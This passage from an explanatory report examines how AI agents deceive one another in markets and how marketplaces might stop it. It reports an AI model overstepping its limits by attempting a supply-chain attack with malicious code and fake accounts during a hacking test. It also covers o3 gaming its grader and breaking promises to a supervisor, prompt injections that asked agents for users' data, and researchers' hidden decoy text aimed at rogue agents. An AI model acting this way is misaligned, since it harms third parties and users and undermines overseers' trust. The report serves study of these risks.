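The taxonomy is the paper's own, but its success rates come from other studies. EarlyTerms' *AI Agent Traps* traces the most quoted figure, 86 per cent, to WASP, a benchmark of web agents. That figure counts partial successes, in which an agent began to follow the planted instruction. Agents completed the attacker's goal much less often. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin says every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. These attacks do not show how often agents will encounter a trap.

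### Who writes the lure?

People have written or requested most of these lures so far. Researchers wrote the Reddit posts and planted the instructions in the copied websites. A language model wrote the descriptions in *ToolTweak*, but researchers had asked it to make a tool as attractive as possible. Agents running simulated vending businesses lied to suppliers without any such request.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to mislead a real person whom nobody had told it to target. AISI had given several models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access deliberately on and some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the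 challenge's 122 runs.

eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) found that Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems depend on). It submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

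The submission was an attempted lure. Maintainers consider code from strangers because much of it is useful, and they listen when several users ask for the same change. Mythos 5 imitated both the helpful stranger and the other users. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the model might have come closer to solving its challenge while harming the maintainer. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

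Anthropic published its own assessment in October. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes it as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also reports that Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. That seems to leave only one such run among the other models' 79 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation and examined whether the model treated the maintainer as real. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

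This weakens the defence that models mislead others in business simulations only because they know they are in a simulation. At least for Mythos 5, the belief that the target was simulated looks more like an excuse for the behaviour than its cause. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though less prominently. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

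In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The trend across model generations therefore seems to differ between companies.

The incident is good evidence that a model can write a lure for a stranger, and create identities to support it, without being asked. It is much weaker evidence about competition, because the maintainer was not a rival. The model was also working on a hacking challenge, where the goal was to break into things, and an agent hired to book flights has less reason to think of fake accounts.

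### Decoys for rogue agents

Defenders can use an agent's habit of obeying text against it. In October 2026, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues did this to a group of agents they had found misusing a public website. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 2,600 attempts by these agents to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. The agents ran on Tencent's cloud platform. Most of their questions were harmless, such as which entrance to a zoo people usually navigate to, but the agents tried to get round Amap's protections and used leaked access keys.

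The researchers published a preliminary report while the agents were still running, then saw a message suggesting that some of the agents had read it. So they added text to the report, invisible to human readers, advertising a service that would fetch web data for agents. The researchers and a Claude agent ran the service themselves and used it to question the agents that visited.

Agents wrote to the researchers. One, after getting help with a fact about a tourist site, thanked them and disclosed that it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox. It refused to give details of its processes and network settings, citing security. It responded to the signal but stayed somewhat wary, like the male fireflies that hover out of reach.

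This may not have been a harmful lure. The advertisement misdescribed who ran the service, but the agent got the check it was looking for and finished its task. The lure does look harmful if the loss falls on the agent's operator, who presumably did not want outsiders to learn where the agent ran. Udinmwen's *Thanks again for your help!* (2026) reports that Tencent blamed third-party AI testing, so it is also disputed who bore the loss.

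The agents' answers also need independent evidence. Some agents in the fleet said they were Claude, but Eicher and colleagues think this was probably wrong. The claim about the Tencent sandbox is better supported because the researchers had separate technical evidence for it.

Invisible text on a web page is a fairly selective decoy, since people reading the page never see it. Even an agent that suspects a decoy may respond to it. In one security company's test, language models looking for ways into a system triggered planted traps 73.4 per cent of the time. When they suspected a trap, they avoided it only 20 per cent of the time, and recognising traps hardly predicted avoiding them (a rank correlation of 0.08). This may be because triggering a trap in a test does the model no harm. In the checking model, a receiver that loses almost nothing to a lure should respond to nearly every signal.

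Decoys can also reach the wrong agents. In early December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool found that ordinary queries returned errors containing instructions for the AI agent that ran them. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agent was asked to supply the computer's login name and public address, the agent's task and the instructions it was working under, as if the service required them before it could continue.

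Supplying whatever a failed request was missing usually helps an agent, and the message exploited that habit. The company said a high rate of requests had triggered the message as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. But the developer got the same response to a single request, as long as it carried the official tool's exact identifier. His checks pointed to Alibaba's own servers as the source, although another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

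The developer handed over nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did. If an honest customer's agent had complied, it would have given the customer's private information to a supplier it had good reason to trust. Alibaba Cloud now promises to use such countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

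## Conditions that make lures pay, and changes that make them fail

Six conditions help lures succeed: agents depend on signals that are usually honest, checking those signals takes effort, a rival's loss is the sender's gain, each party is rewarded only for its own success, senders are anonymous or rarely met again, and senders change their signals faster than receivers adapt. The first two applied to Alibaba Cloud's error message. A lure doesn't need all six. A predatory firefly, for example, does not compete with the males it lures and eats.

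### The six conditions

A diversionary lure benefits its sender only if the sender gains from a rival's loss, and that gain is larger when the two compete more directly. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated online shops run by language models. The models rarely invented product features when they sold something distinctive, but did so much more often when several shops sold nearly the same thing. These lies misled buyers rather than rivals, but they were profitable because they took sales from rivals. Making rivalry less direct would weaken this condition. In the robot arena, a food source with room for all ten robots could do this.

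Without a shared stake, a sender has no reason to care how much its lure harms the victim. Suppose the sender receives a share *s* of whatever the victim gains or loses. If a lure gives the sender *g* and makes the victim lose *c*, it stops benefiting the sender once *s* is greater than *g*/*c*. In the first example of a lure, the sender gained 3 and the receiver lost 6, so any share above a half would make the lure unprofitable. The strongest evidence comes from the evolved robots, whose signals grew more reliable as relatedness rose. Designers of AI agents can create a shared stake by tying part of each agent's reward to the group's results.

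Receivers that depend on usually honest signals cannot protect themselves from lures by ignoring every signal. In the simulated stock markets, traders generally earned less when they could not read the order book. Receivers would depend less on such signals if they had a source of information that the sender did not control.

The evidence on how the resources needed for checking affect lures is less direct. In the checking model, lures become rarer as checks take fewer resources, but few experiments have changed only this factor. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) let buyers challenge a purchase for $1, and cheating fell. But sellers caught cheating also lost a deposit, which may have mattered more. Receivers could reduce the resources needed for checking by sharing the results.

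A sender has no future trade to lose if it will never meet its victim again or if the victim will not recognise it. Lei and colleagues asked GPT-4o sellers about their plans in a market that had ratings but no deposits. Every seller planned to cheat before leaving the market, and about 63 per cent planned to return under a new identity. These figures describe intentions, but the researchers also saw sellers return under new names. The obvious change is to give senders identities they cannot easily discard.

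Finally, a sender can keep deceiving receivers by changing its signals. The best evidence is the experiment in which babblers kept responding to drongo alarms when the call changed. A language model can change its signals in seconds by rewriting a product listing. Receivers can make this tactic less effective by distrusting the sender instead of the particular signal, as Siberian jays seem to do.

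### What a reputation is worth

A reputation deters a lure if the sender would lose more by losing the reputation than it would gain from the lure. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured what a good reputation was worth to an established postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. The dealer put together 200 matched pairs of lots of old postcards. In each pair, he sold one randomly chosen lot under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names, with the same service.

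The dealer sold 63 per cent of the lots under his usual name and 56 per cent under the new ones. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more for the established name, with a margin of error running from about 1 per cent less to nearly 19 per cent more. Some of the difference may have come from loyal customers, who made up a larger share of the bidders under his usual name.

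On a $15 lot, a premium of 8.1 per cent is about $1.20. If a seller took $15, sent nothing and lost only this premium on each later sale, the theft would cost more than it earned after 13 such sales. A seller who planned to make fewer sales than that would have a reason to cheat. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that negative feedback for eBay sellers rose by 44 per cent before they left the site.

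Buyers also have to notice bad ratings. In a second experiment, the dealer sold 35 more pairs of lots under the new names, some of which now had one or two negative ratings. The negative ratings had no measurable effect. The sample was small, but Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which hardly changed. AI agents might notice more bad ratings, because they can easily read every rating.

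The researchers faked the negative ratings. eBay accepted ratings only after a completed sale, so they used invented accounts to buy postcards from the new seller names and then left complaints. A seller could buy praise in the same way, and a competitor could plant complaints. A marketplace can make fake ratings more expensive by giving less weight to ratings from new accounts, but a seller planning one large theft may still find them worth buying.

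### Ratings among AI agents

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a market of 100 language-model agents that could rate one another. Buyers could inspect goods at a meeting but not before a delivery. After 30 simulated days, the researchers put five models in turn in charge of the same 20 agents for another week, sometimes with instructions to exploit other traders.

With ordinary instructions, 15.4 per cent of the sellers' agreed deals ended with both sides confirming the sale of an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than promised. With instructions to exploit others, the figure was 33.4 per cent, and average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33. Most of the extra money came from items the sellers never had. Ratings did not make cheating unprofitable within a week, but a bad reputation may take longer to reduce earnings. The researchers varied the instructions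 but not the rating system, so the results do not show how much cheating the ratings prevented.

Some failures were not lures. All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer even with ordinary instructions, and they did so more often under deadline pressure. An agent could easily make this mistake if it lost track of its stock.

Yang and colleagues tried to improve the rating system itself. A platform often cannot tell whether a seller's claims are true, so they designed a penalty based only on complaints, some of which are mistaken. After each round, a seller's reputation falls by

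*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

before a small automatic recovery. Here *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* is an allowance for mistaken complaints, *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* and *λ* set the severity. In their simulations, *τ* was about 7.5 per cent and *λ* about 3.6. A seller with a complaint rate of 5 per cent lost nothing. At 20 per cent, the penalty applied to the 12.5 points above the allowance, and was 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The model assumes that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the same lie brings fewer complaints.

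The allowance partly answers the objection that suspicion destroys useful trade. Honest sellers lost 9 per cent of their sales under a strong flat penalty, but none under the penalty with an allowance. However, a perfectly calculating seller could stay just below the allowance and mislead about 2 per cent of buyers.

The reputation penalty alone barely changed how often the models lied. Lying fell substantially only when the models also received a short note after their score dropped, reminding them to reconsider their behaviour. Without a lasting memory of the lesson, they went back to lying when their reputation recovered. Telling the models to be honest had left fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent.

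A marketplace may be unable to add such a note to someone else's agent, but it can still lower the agent's rating and so send it fewer customers. This protects buyers even if the agent keeps lying. Yang and colleagues did not test groups of merchants colluding to defeat the system.

### When a new name is free

A cheat can escape a bad rating by starting again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much cooperation this destroys. In their model, strangers meet in pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, while the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats earn nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction *α* of the players.

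If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. If names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Newcomers therefore have to do worse than established players, or everyone would cheat and come back. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway. The average payoff per round is then about

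1 − *α*/(2 − *α*).

Distrust of newcomers reduces the value players get by about 5 per cent, compared with full cooperation, if they stay for an average of ten rounds, and by about 14 per cent if they stay for four. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, so some distrust of honest newcomers is unavoidable while new names are free.

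This could be a serious problem for AI agents, because a company can create a new one for every task. If each agent has its own reputation, almost all of them will be newcomers. A new agent can start with its owner's record, good or bad, if the reputation belongs to the company.

An entry fee would also make new names less attractive, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out poorer honest players. They suggest giving each person a single pseudonym for each marketplace. An issuer checks that the person has not had one before, then signs the new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The person stays anonymous but cannot get another pseudonym after cheating.

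*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a related check for AI agents, proof of personhood, which would establish that a unique human is behind an account, perhaps through the person's social connections or an iris scan. Criminals could still pay to use other people's identities, but each person could supply only one name, so repeated cheating would cost more than it does when names are free.

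### Deposits and escrow

A deposit can deter a sender that has no reputation and never expects to meet its victim again. In Lei and colleagues' market, a seller made $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality. The deceived buyer lost $4. In one version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who challenged a false claim paid $1 and received the deposit.

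A seller who lost such a challenge was therefore $2 down, and the buyer was $3 ahead. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, a lie earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars. When *p* is above a quarter, this is less than the $4 from honest selling, so buyers do not have to challenge every claim.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
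| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' net benefit | 776 | 1,485 |

These averages come from only five runs of each version, all with GPT-4o as both buyer and seller. The deposits also did little to reduce cheating when the researchers added messages about a price war. Those markets averaged 8.0 counterfeit sales with deposits and 9.8 without.

Even without deposits, markets under financial pressure had only about 7 to 10 counterfeit sales, far fewer than the original 45.8. Sellers in these markets could also talk to one another. Something about the conversations may have reduced cheating more than the deposits did, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other markets.

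Deposits also make imperfect checks more useful. In the example from the checking model, a check had to catch more than 90 per cent of lures to deter them. If a caught sender also forfeits a deposit as large as the prize for a successful lure, catching more than 45 per cent is enough.

However, someone has to decide who gets the deposit. A challenge always revealed the truth in the simulation, but in a real market, a buyer who could win a false challenge on the same terms would gain $7, so the deposit might encourage a new kind of fraud. Friedman and Resnick note that bonds need a central authority and that escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, adds transaction costs. Resnick and colleagues report that eBay users rarely chose escrow.

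Marketplaces could require deposits only for claims that are easy to test, such as whether a currency tool returns the right exchange rate. Unlike an entry fee, a deposit goes back to honest sellers, but small sellers may still struggle to set aside the money.

### Verified agents and signed tools

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents carry signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller had completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent elsewhere could check the marketplace's signature. This would let an honest seller take its reputation to a new market. It would also make the issuer a target, because a marketplace that sold false credentials could deceive buyers in many other markets.

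They also suggest giving each agent a digital identifier linked to a cryptographic key. But one type, intended for disposable agents, needs no registration. An agent that cheated under such an identifier could easily create another, which brings back the problem of easily replaced names. The identifier needs to be tied to something harder to replace, such as a person, a company or a deposit.

A signature on a tool can show who published it and that nobody has changed it since. This helps an agent reject a copy that uses a trusted tool's name, but it doesn't show that the tool's description is true or that the publisher is acting in the user's interests. Alibaba Cloud's misleading message seems to have come from the company's own servers, so a valid signature could have made it more convincing.

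Identity checks may also exclude small sellers. Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility of outlawing transactions with unregistered agents. A large company could handle the registration paperwork, but a hobbyist who publishes a free tool might give up. A marketplace could instead let unverified sellers make small sales, or let their tools run without access to private data. Cryptographic proofs could also let a seller show that it is registered without revealing its name.

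Tomašev and colleagues offer these ideas as proposals and do not test them. They recommend trying them first in small, supervised markets.

### Independent testing of listings

A marketplace could test a product by buying it, or a tool by running it, before recommending it. Suppose one test takes 200 points, split equally among 1,000 agents who share the result. Each agent contributes 0.2 points, compared with 2 for a private check in the earlier example. If the test is reliable and a victim loses 40 points to a lure, the model predicts that lures will fall from 5 per cent of signals to 0.5 per cent.

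There is some evidence from human markets that independent assessments can substitute for a seller's reputation. Resnick and colleagues review an eBay study of trading cards in which negative feedback reduced the chance of a sale unless a professional had graded the card. In a study of comic books, reputation also mattered more for ungraded comics.

A tool can pass its test and then change, or behave differently when it detects the tester. The marketplace could repeat the tests without warning, using accounts that look like ordinary customers. Such tests work better for an exchange rate than for a claim that a product is organic, which even an attentive buyer may be unable to verify. Yang and colleagues designed their complaint system for claims that are hard to verify, but it can help only if misled buyers eventually realise something is wrong.

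### Rewards tied to group results

The evidence for shared rewards comes from robots and reinforcement learners, not from language-model agents trading in a market. Pooling rewards in such a market could create a different problem.

In the vending-machine example, keeping to the agreed price more than doubled every seller's profit. Sellers that pooled their profits would have less reason to trick one another but more reason to keep that agreement, at their customers' expense. Lei and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language-model agents colluded in auctions.

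Designers could include customers in the group by basing part of each seller's reward on how well its customers do. A seller would then lose some reward by misleading them. But someone would have to measure how well customers do, and a seller might learn to raise its score without helping them, for example by persuading unhappy customers to leave good reviews. Independent tests would be harder to influence this way.

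### Liability for the owner

An owner who keeps the profits from a lure but pays none of the victim's losses has little reason to look for lures in the agent's records. Liability would give the owner a reason to look. Results from BazaarBench suggest that liability could matter, because the owner's instructions strongly affected how often agents exploited others. When instructed to exploit others, GPT-5.4 completed sales of missing or misdescribed goods in 55.5 per cent of its agreed deals as a seller.

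*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulated markets where four language-model experts compete for four language-model customers. Separate versions of the market have liability, verifiable services or neither, which helps distinguish the effects of the two remedies. The agents play only once, so an expert has no reputation to protect. A simulation can apply liability automatically, but a court first has to find the agent's owner.

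It also has to decide who was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible sources of harm, including a faulty model, a malicious user and an attack by another agent. They propose treating a group of agents that act together as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. Tamper-proof records would help investigators work out what happened.

Holding owners liable for lures they did not intend might discourage people from using helpful agents. But as the spoofing cases suggest, requiring proof of intent could leave nobody responsible. One compromise would make owners repay victims' losses whatever they intended, but punish only those who knew about the lure or ignored clear warnings. Insurance could cover honest mistakes, although it would weaken the deterrent unless careless owners paid more for it.

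### Responding faster

Courts and human moderators may be too slow to stop an agent that changes its signals every few minutes. Tomašev and colleagues propose automated monitors that can freeze suspicious transactions, with human experts handling the hardest cases. These monitors would also receive signals, so a deceptive agent could try to mislead them.

Yang and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that the speed of the response matters. Merchants told to lie just enough to avoid a penalty misled 52 to 71 per cent of buyers under a system that waited for complaints to build up. Under the proposed penalty, which responded to excess complaints every round, they still misled 24 to 35 per cent.

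| Condition | Remedy | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's loss is the sender's gain | Less direct rivalry | Yang and colleagues' language-model merchants | Extractive lures can work without rivalry |
| Individual rewards and no shared stake | Rewards tied to group or customer results | Evolved robots and reinforcement learners | Collusion against outsiders |
| Dependence on usually honest signals | Independent test results | Graded collectibles on eBay | Products can change after testing |
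| Costly checking | Shared tests, or deposits with cheap challenges | The checking model; Lei and colleagues' GPT-4o markets | False challenges and disputed results |
| Anonymous senders or few repeat meetings | Ratings, lasting identities and owner liability | eBay for ratings; Friedman and Resnick's model for identities; simulations that include liability | Fake ratings, borrowed identities and owners who cannot be found |
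| Signals change faster than receivers adapt | Distrust of the sender, with rapid penalties | Jays and Yang and colleagues' merchants | New identities and monitors that agents can fool |

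## Whether AI agents in shared markets will come to lure one another

A marketplace needs deposits, independent tests and lasting identities only if agents would otherwise lure one another. The argument that they would runs as follows:

1. Agents with conflicting interests will rely on one another's signals.
2. Some of those signals will raise one agent's payoff by lowering another's.
3. Training, self-revision and customers' choice of vendor all favour agents with higher payoffs.
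4. Honesty training and outside checks will not fully cancel that pressure.
5. So lures will appear, and some will persist.

The conclusion is modest, since it would be true even if only one message in a million in a market were a lure. The more interesting question is how strongly each premise holds. Premise 2 needs little defence because spoofed orders already work this way, but the other premises are more open to question.

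### Do agents rely on one another yet?

Trading programs already lure one another. They read one another's orders, and bots on Ethereum have lost millions of dollars to bait. When language-model agents choose a tool or a product, they rely on text from parties with a stake in the choice, but a person or a company is usually responsible for that text. Agents that email their rivals mostly do so in simulations.

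Tomašev and colleagues expect this to change. They point to new standards, such as Agent2Agent, that let agents from different makers work together, and they predict that a large economy of agents trading with one another will emerge by accident unless somebody designs it. But a standard for exchanging messages does not show how much agents buy from one another. A better measure would be the share of sales in which one program wrote the offer and another accepted it, with no person reading the offer or the acceptance.

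In one scenario from Tomašev and colleagues, two personal assistants want the same hotel for the same dates. Suppose that only one room is left, and that assistants often share travel information. One assistant falsely reports that the hotel's lift is broken, so the other, whose user needs a wheelchair, books somewhere worse. That would be a diversionary lure. Tomašev and colleagues expect assistants to negotiate far faster than people can follow, so the users might never hear about it.

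So agents in finance already rely on rivals' signals. It is reasonable to expect the same in ordinary commerce, but there is little evidence yet from measured trade.

### Three ways a lure could arise

An agent may lure another because its owner asked it to, because it devised the lure while planning, or because training made luring a habit. Any of these could produce the same message, so the message alone is poor evidence of its origin.

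| Origin | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for it | The request is in the agent's instructions, and the lures stop when someone deletes it | The agent sends lures even when its owner tells it to deal honestly |
| The agent devises it | The lure fits the details of this market, and stops when the agent learns that it no longer pays | The agent sends the same lure where it has nothing to gain |
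| Training makes it a habit | Luring increases between saved versions of the model, and continues for a while where it does not pay | The model lured just as often before the training |

A lure can have more than one of these origins. An owner who writes "do whatever it takes" makes a lure easier for the agent to justify, even without asking for one. Claude Mythos 5's fake accounts are good evidence that an agent can devise a lure. The sales pitches in El and Zou's study are better evidence of a habit, because they became more deceptive as the models learned what won approval.

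*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with loopholes in their rules, which language models often learned to exploit without being told to. Exploiting a rule is not the same as misleading another agent, but training could reinforce both habits in the same way.

The remedy depends on why an agent sets lures. Liability should discourage owners from requesting them, and removing the gain should discourage an agent that plans them. If luring is a habit, it may continue after the gain is gone, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

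### Does training favour luring?

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, along with whatever else those outputs have in common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. For a trait that an observer can score from the outputs alone, the change in its average level after one training step is

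Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

Here *s* is an output's score for the trait, *ω* is the factor by which the training step changes that output's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's messages are lures, and a step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. Lures then rise to 12 per cent of messages, and the covariance is 0.02. If the model never sends a lure, the covariance is zero, because there are no lures for training to make more likely.

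The equation applies regardless of why the luring messages did well. In a toy experiment, Soubki and colleagues rewarded one quality of a program's outputs and tracked a second trait that had no effect on the reward. The second trait spread when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality and declined when it was negatively correlated, an effect they call hitchhiking. Lures could spread in the same way if skilful bargainers tended to use them, even if the lures themselves earned nothing. They could also die out if the worst bargainers used them most.

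Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions. The prompts included a suggested answer that was sometimes wrong, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. The equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions swayed the model as training went on. This supports using the equation to measure how a trait spreads, but the experiment had no market or rivals.

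*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduces a related framework, trait selection decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it against several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis.

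The prediction matters for lures because a model trained in one market may learn only that market's tricks, while a model trained on thousands of different tasks has more to gain from a general rule, such as finding out what earns a high score and doing it. In a market that scores agents by profit, an agent following this rule would use a lure whenever doing so was profitable.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a real model had learned something like this rule. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Such a rule is hard to detect because a model that seeks high scores from its grader (the program that scores its work) usually behaves just like one that seeks to do what its developers intend. The model's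 written reasoning may not reveal the difference either, since a model can act on a belief about the grader without stating it.

The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. A model that follows its developers should be more honest in the first case, and one that follows the grader in the second.

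In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports that the gap also grew in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator. The measure seems sound. When Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, the average gap on a question of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

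The late version's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. The model was already breaking most of its promises, so believing that the grader rewards completion did not cause this behaviour, but believing that the grader rewards honesty stopped it. A model like this might deal honestly in any market where it thought someone was scoring honesty, and break promises elsewhere.

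This is the best evidence for premise 3, but it is only indirect evidence about lures. The promise was to a supervisor, not a competitor, and companies normally give a model safety training before release. The effect may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce a reward-seeker.

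According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the reasons for expecting models to seek reward also make several similar motives plausible. A test for reward-seeking alone could therefore miss a model that had learned a different motive, such as being chosen by customers.

Agents that rewrite their own instructions can change without further training. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolving Deception* that bidding agents became more deceptive when they did this. Even before the revision, six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single bids, although their instructions did not mention deception. A model that could see each bidder's true abilities audited the bids, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators.

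When Ying and colleagues explicitly allowed deception, the agents told more lies in their bids but did not win more often. In longer exchanges between two bidders, permission to deceive lowered the recorded win rate in six of seven pairings and left the other unchanged. So even if competition favours some lying, we can't assume that it favours ever more of it.

Customers' choice of vendor probably adds to the pressure, because owners can see how much an agent earned more easily than how it earned it. But owners don't have to choose the most profitable agent if it also brings complaints and lawsuits, so this part of the premise depends on what owners can see and who pays for the harm.

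### Does honesty training carry over to markets?

Claude Opus 5 seemed unusually honest in other tests but broke truces in the vending simulation. Anthropic could hardly have trained it for every situation, so its behavior in new ones depends on how far its training generalizes.

Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, model this problem mathematically. A developer can train an agent in some situations but not in others. The agent behaves as trained in those situations and follows its own preferences elsewhere, which may differ from the developer's. Training can shift those preferences, because the agent adopts new ones that balance fitting its new behavior with staying close to its old preferences.

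How far honesty spreads then depends on which preferences the agent could end up with. If it can only become more or less honest in every setting at once, training it on medical questions will also improve its conduct in a market. But if it can be honest with patients and ruthless with competitors, it can satisfy its training without changing how it behaves in the market. Gao and Wolitzky find that when any pattern of preferences is possible, the developer should not count on the effects of training to spread. When they can spread, the developer does best to overshoot deliberately, for example by teaching a model to be stricter about honesty in training than it would ever need to be in use.

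Evidence from language models is fairly encouraging. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in health, science, education and other fields, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and fairness. OpenAI reports that the improvements extended well beyond the training situations and persisted under adversarial pressure.

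In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with open models and their own data. The smaller of OpenAI's open models improved in fields outside its training and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect the training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

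Resisting instructions to take on a bad character is different from resisting a chance to profit from deception. In a market, an agent can have a reason to deceive without being told to, because honesty sometimes earns less. The obvious experiment is to run a model against the same rivals in a competitive simulation before and after this kind of training, and count its lures each time.

Less encouragingly, Ying and colleagues report that deceptive bidding strategies worked across many kinds of contract, while honest ones often failed outside the setting where an agent had developed them. One plausible reason is that an honest bid has to rest on what the bidder can do, whereas a false claim of ten years' experience suits almost any client. But these strategies were written instructions that an agent revised once, so the result does not show that honesty instilled by training would weaken in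 the same way.

An agent could also become less honest if it keeps learning after its release. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and that counts how often each choice is rewarded. Suppose people have rewarded it 90 times for following the rule and 10 times for completing the task, so it breaks the rule 10 per cent of the time. It then moves to a setting that rewards only completion. After 20 rewards there, completion accounts for 30 of 120 rewards, and the agent breaks the rule 25 per cent of the time. After 80 rewards in the new setting, it breaks the rule half the time.

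If the agent had started with ten times as much experience of people, it would have taken 800 rewards to reach one half. The effects of deeper training last longer, but the rate of violations still starts to rise at once. An agent that forgets old experience would change faster. The model is much simpler than a language model, and the researchers' experiments used only small neural networks, but it describes a real risk for a company that trains an honest model and then lets it learn from its profits.

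Outside checks almost certainly won't eliminate lures entirely, because any check that takes effort leaves room for a few. But if checks took a hundredth of the effort, lures might become too rare for most users to notice.

### Copies of one model

Many agents in a market may be copies of a few popular models. Evolved robots gave more reliable signals when the members of their group were more closely related, so perhaps copies of the same model would not lure one another.

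Applied to lures, Hamilton's rule from biology predicts that luring can spread only if the sender's gain is greater than the victim's loss multiplied by the relatedness between the two. Relatedness therefore has the same effect as a share in the victim's losses. Among identical copies, luring could spread only if the sender gained more than the victim lost.

But the rule depends on how selection works. Evolution kept or discarded a robot's whole set of genes, so a signal that harmed the robot's copies also harmed the genes that produced it. Reinforcement learning can reward the sender for its message without counting the receiver's loss, even when both agents share the same network. The network would then learn to send lures and to distrust them, but not to spare copies of itself. That would change if the developer rewarded the agents for their combined earnings, or kept whichever model's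 copies earned the most in total.

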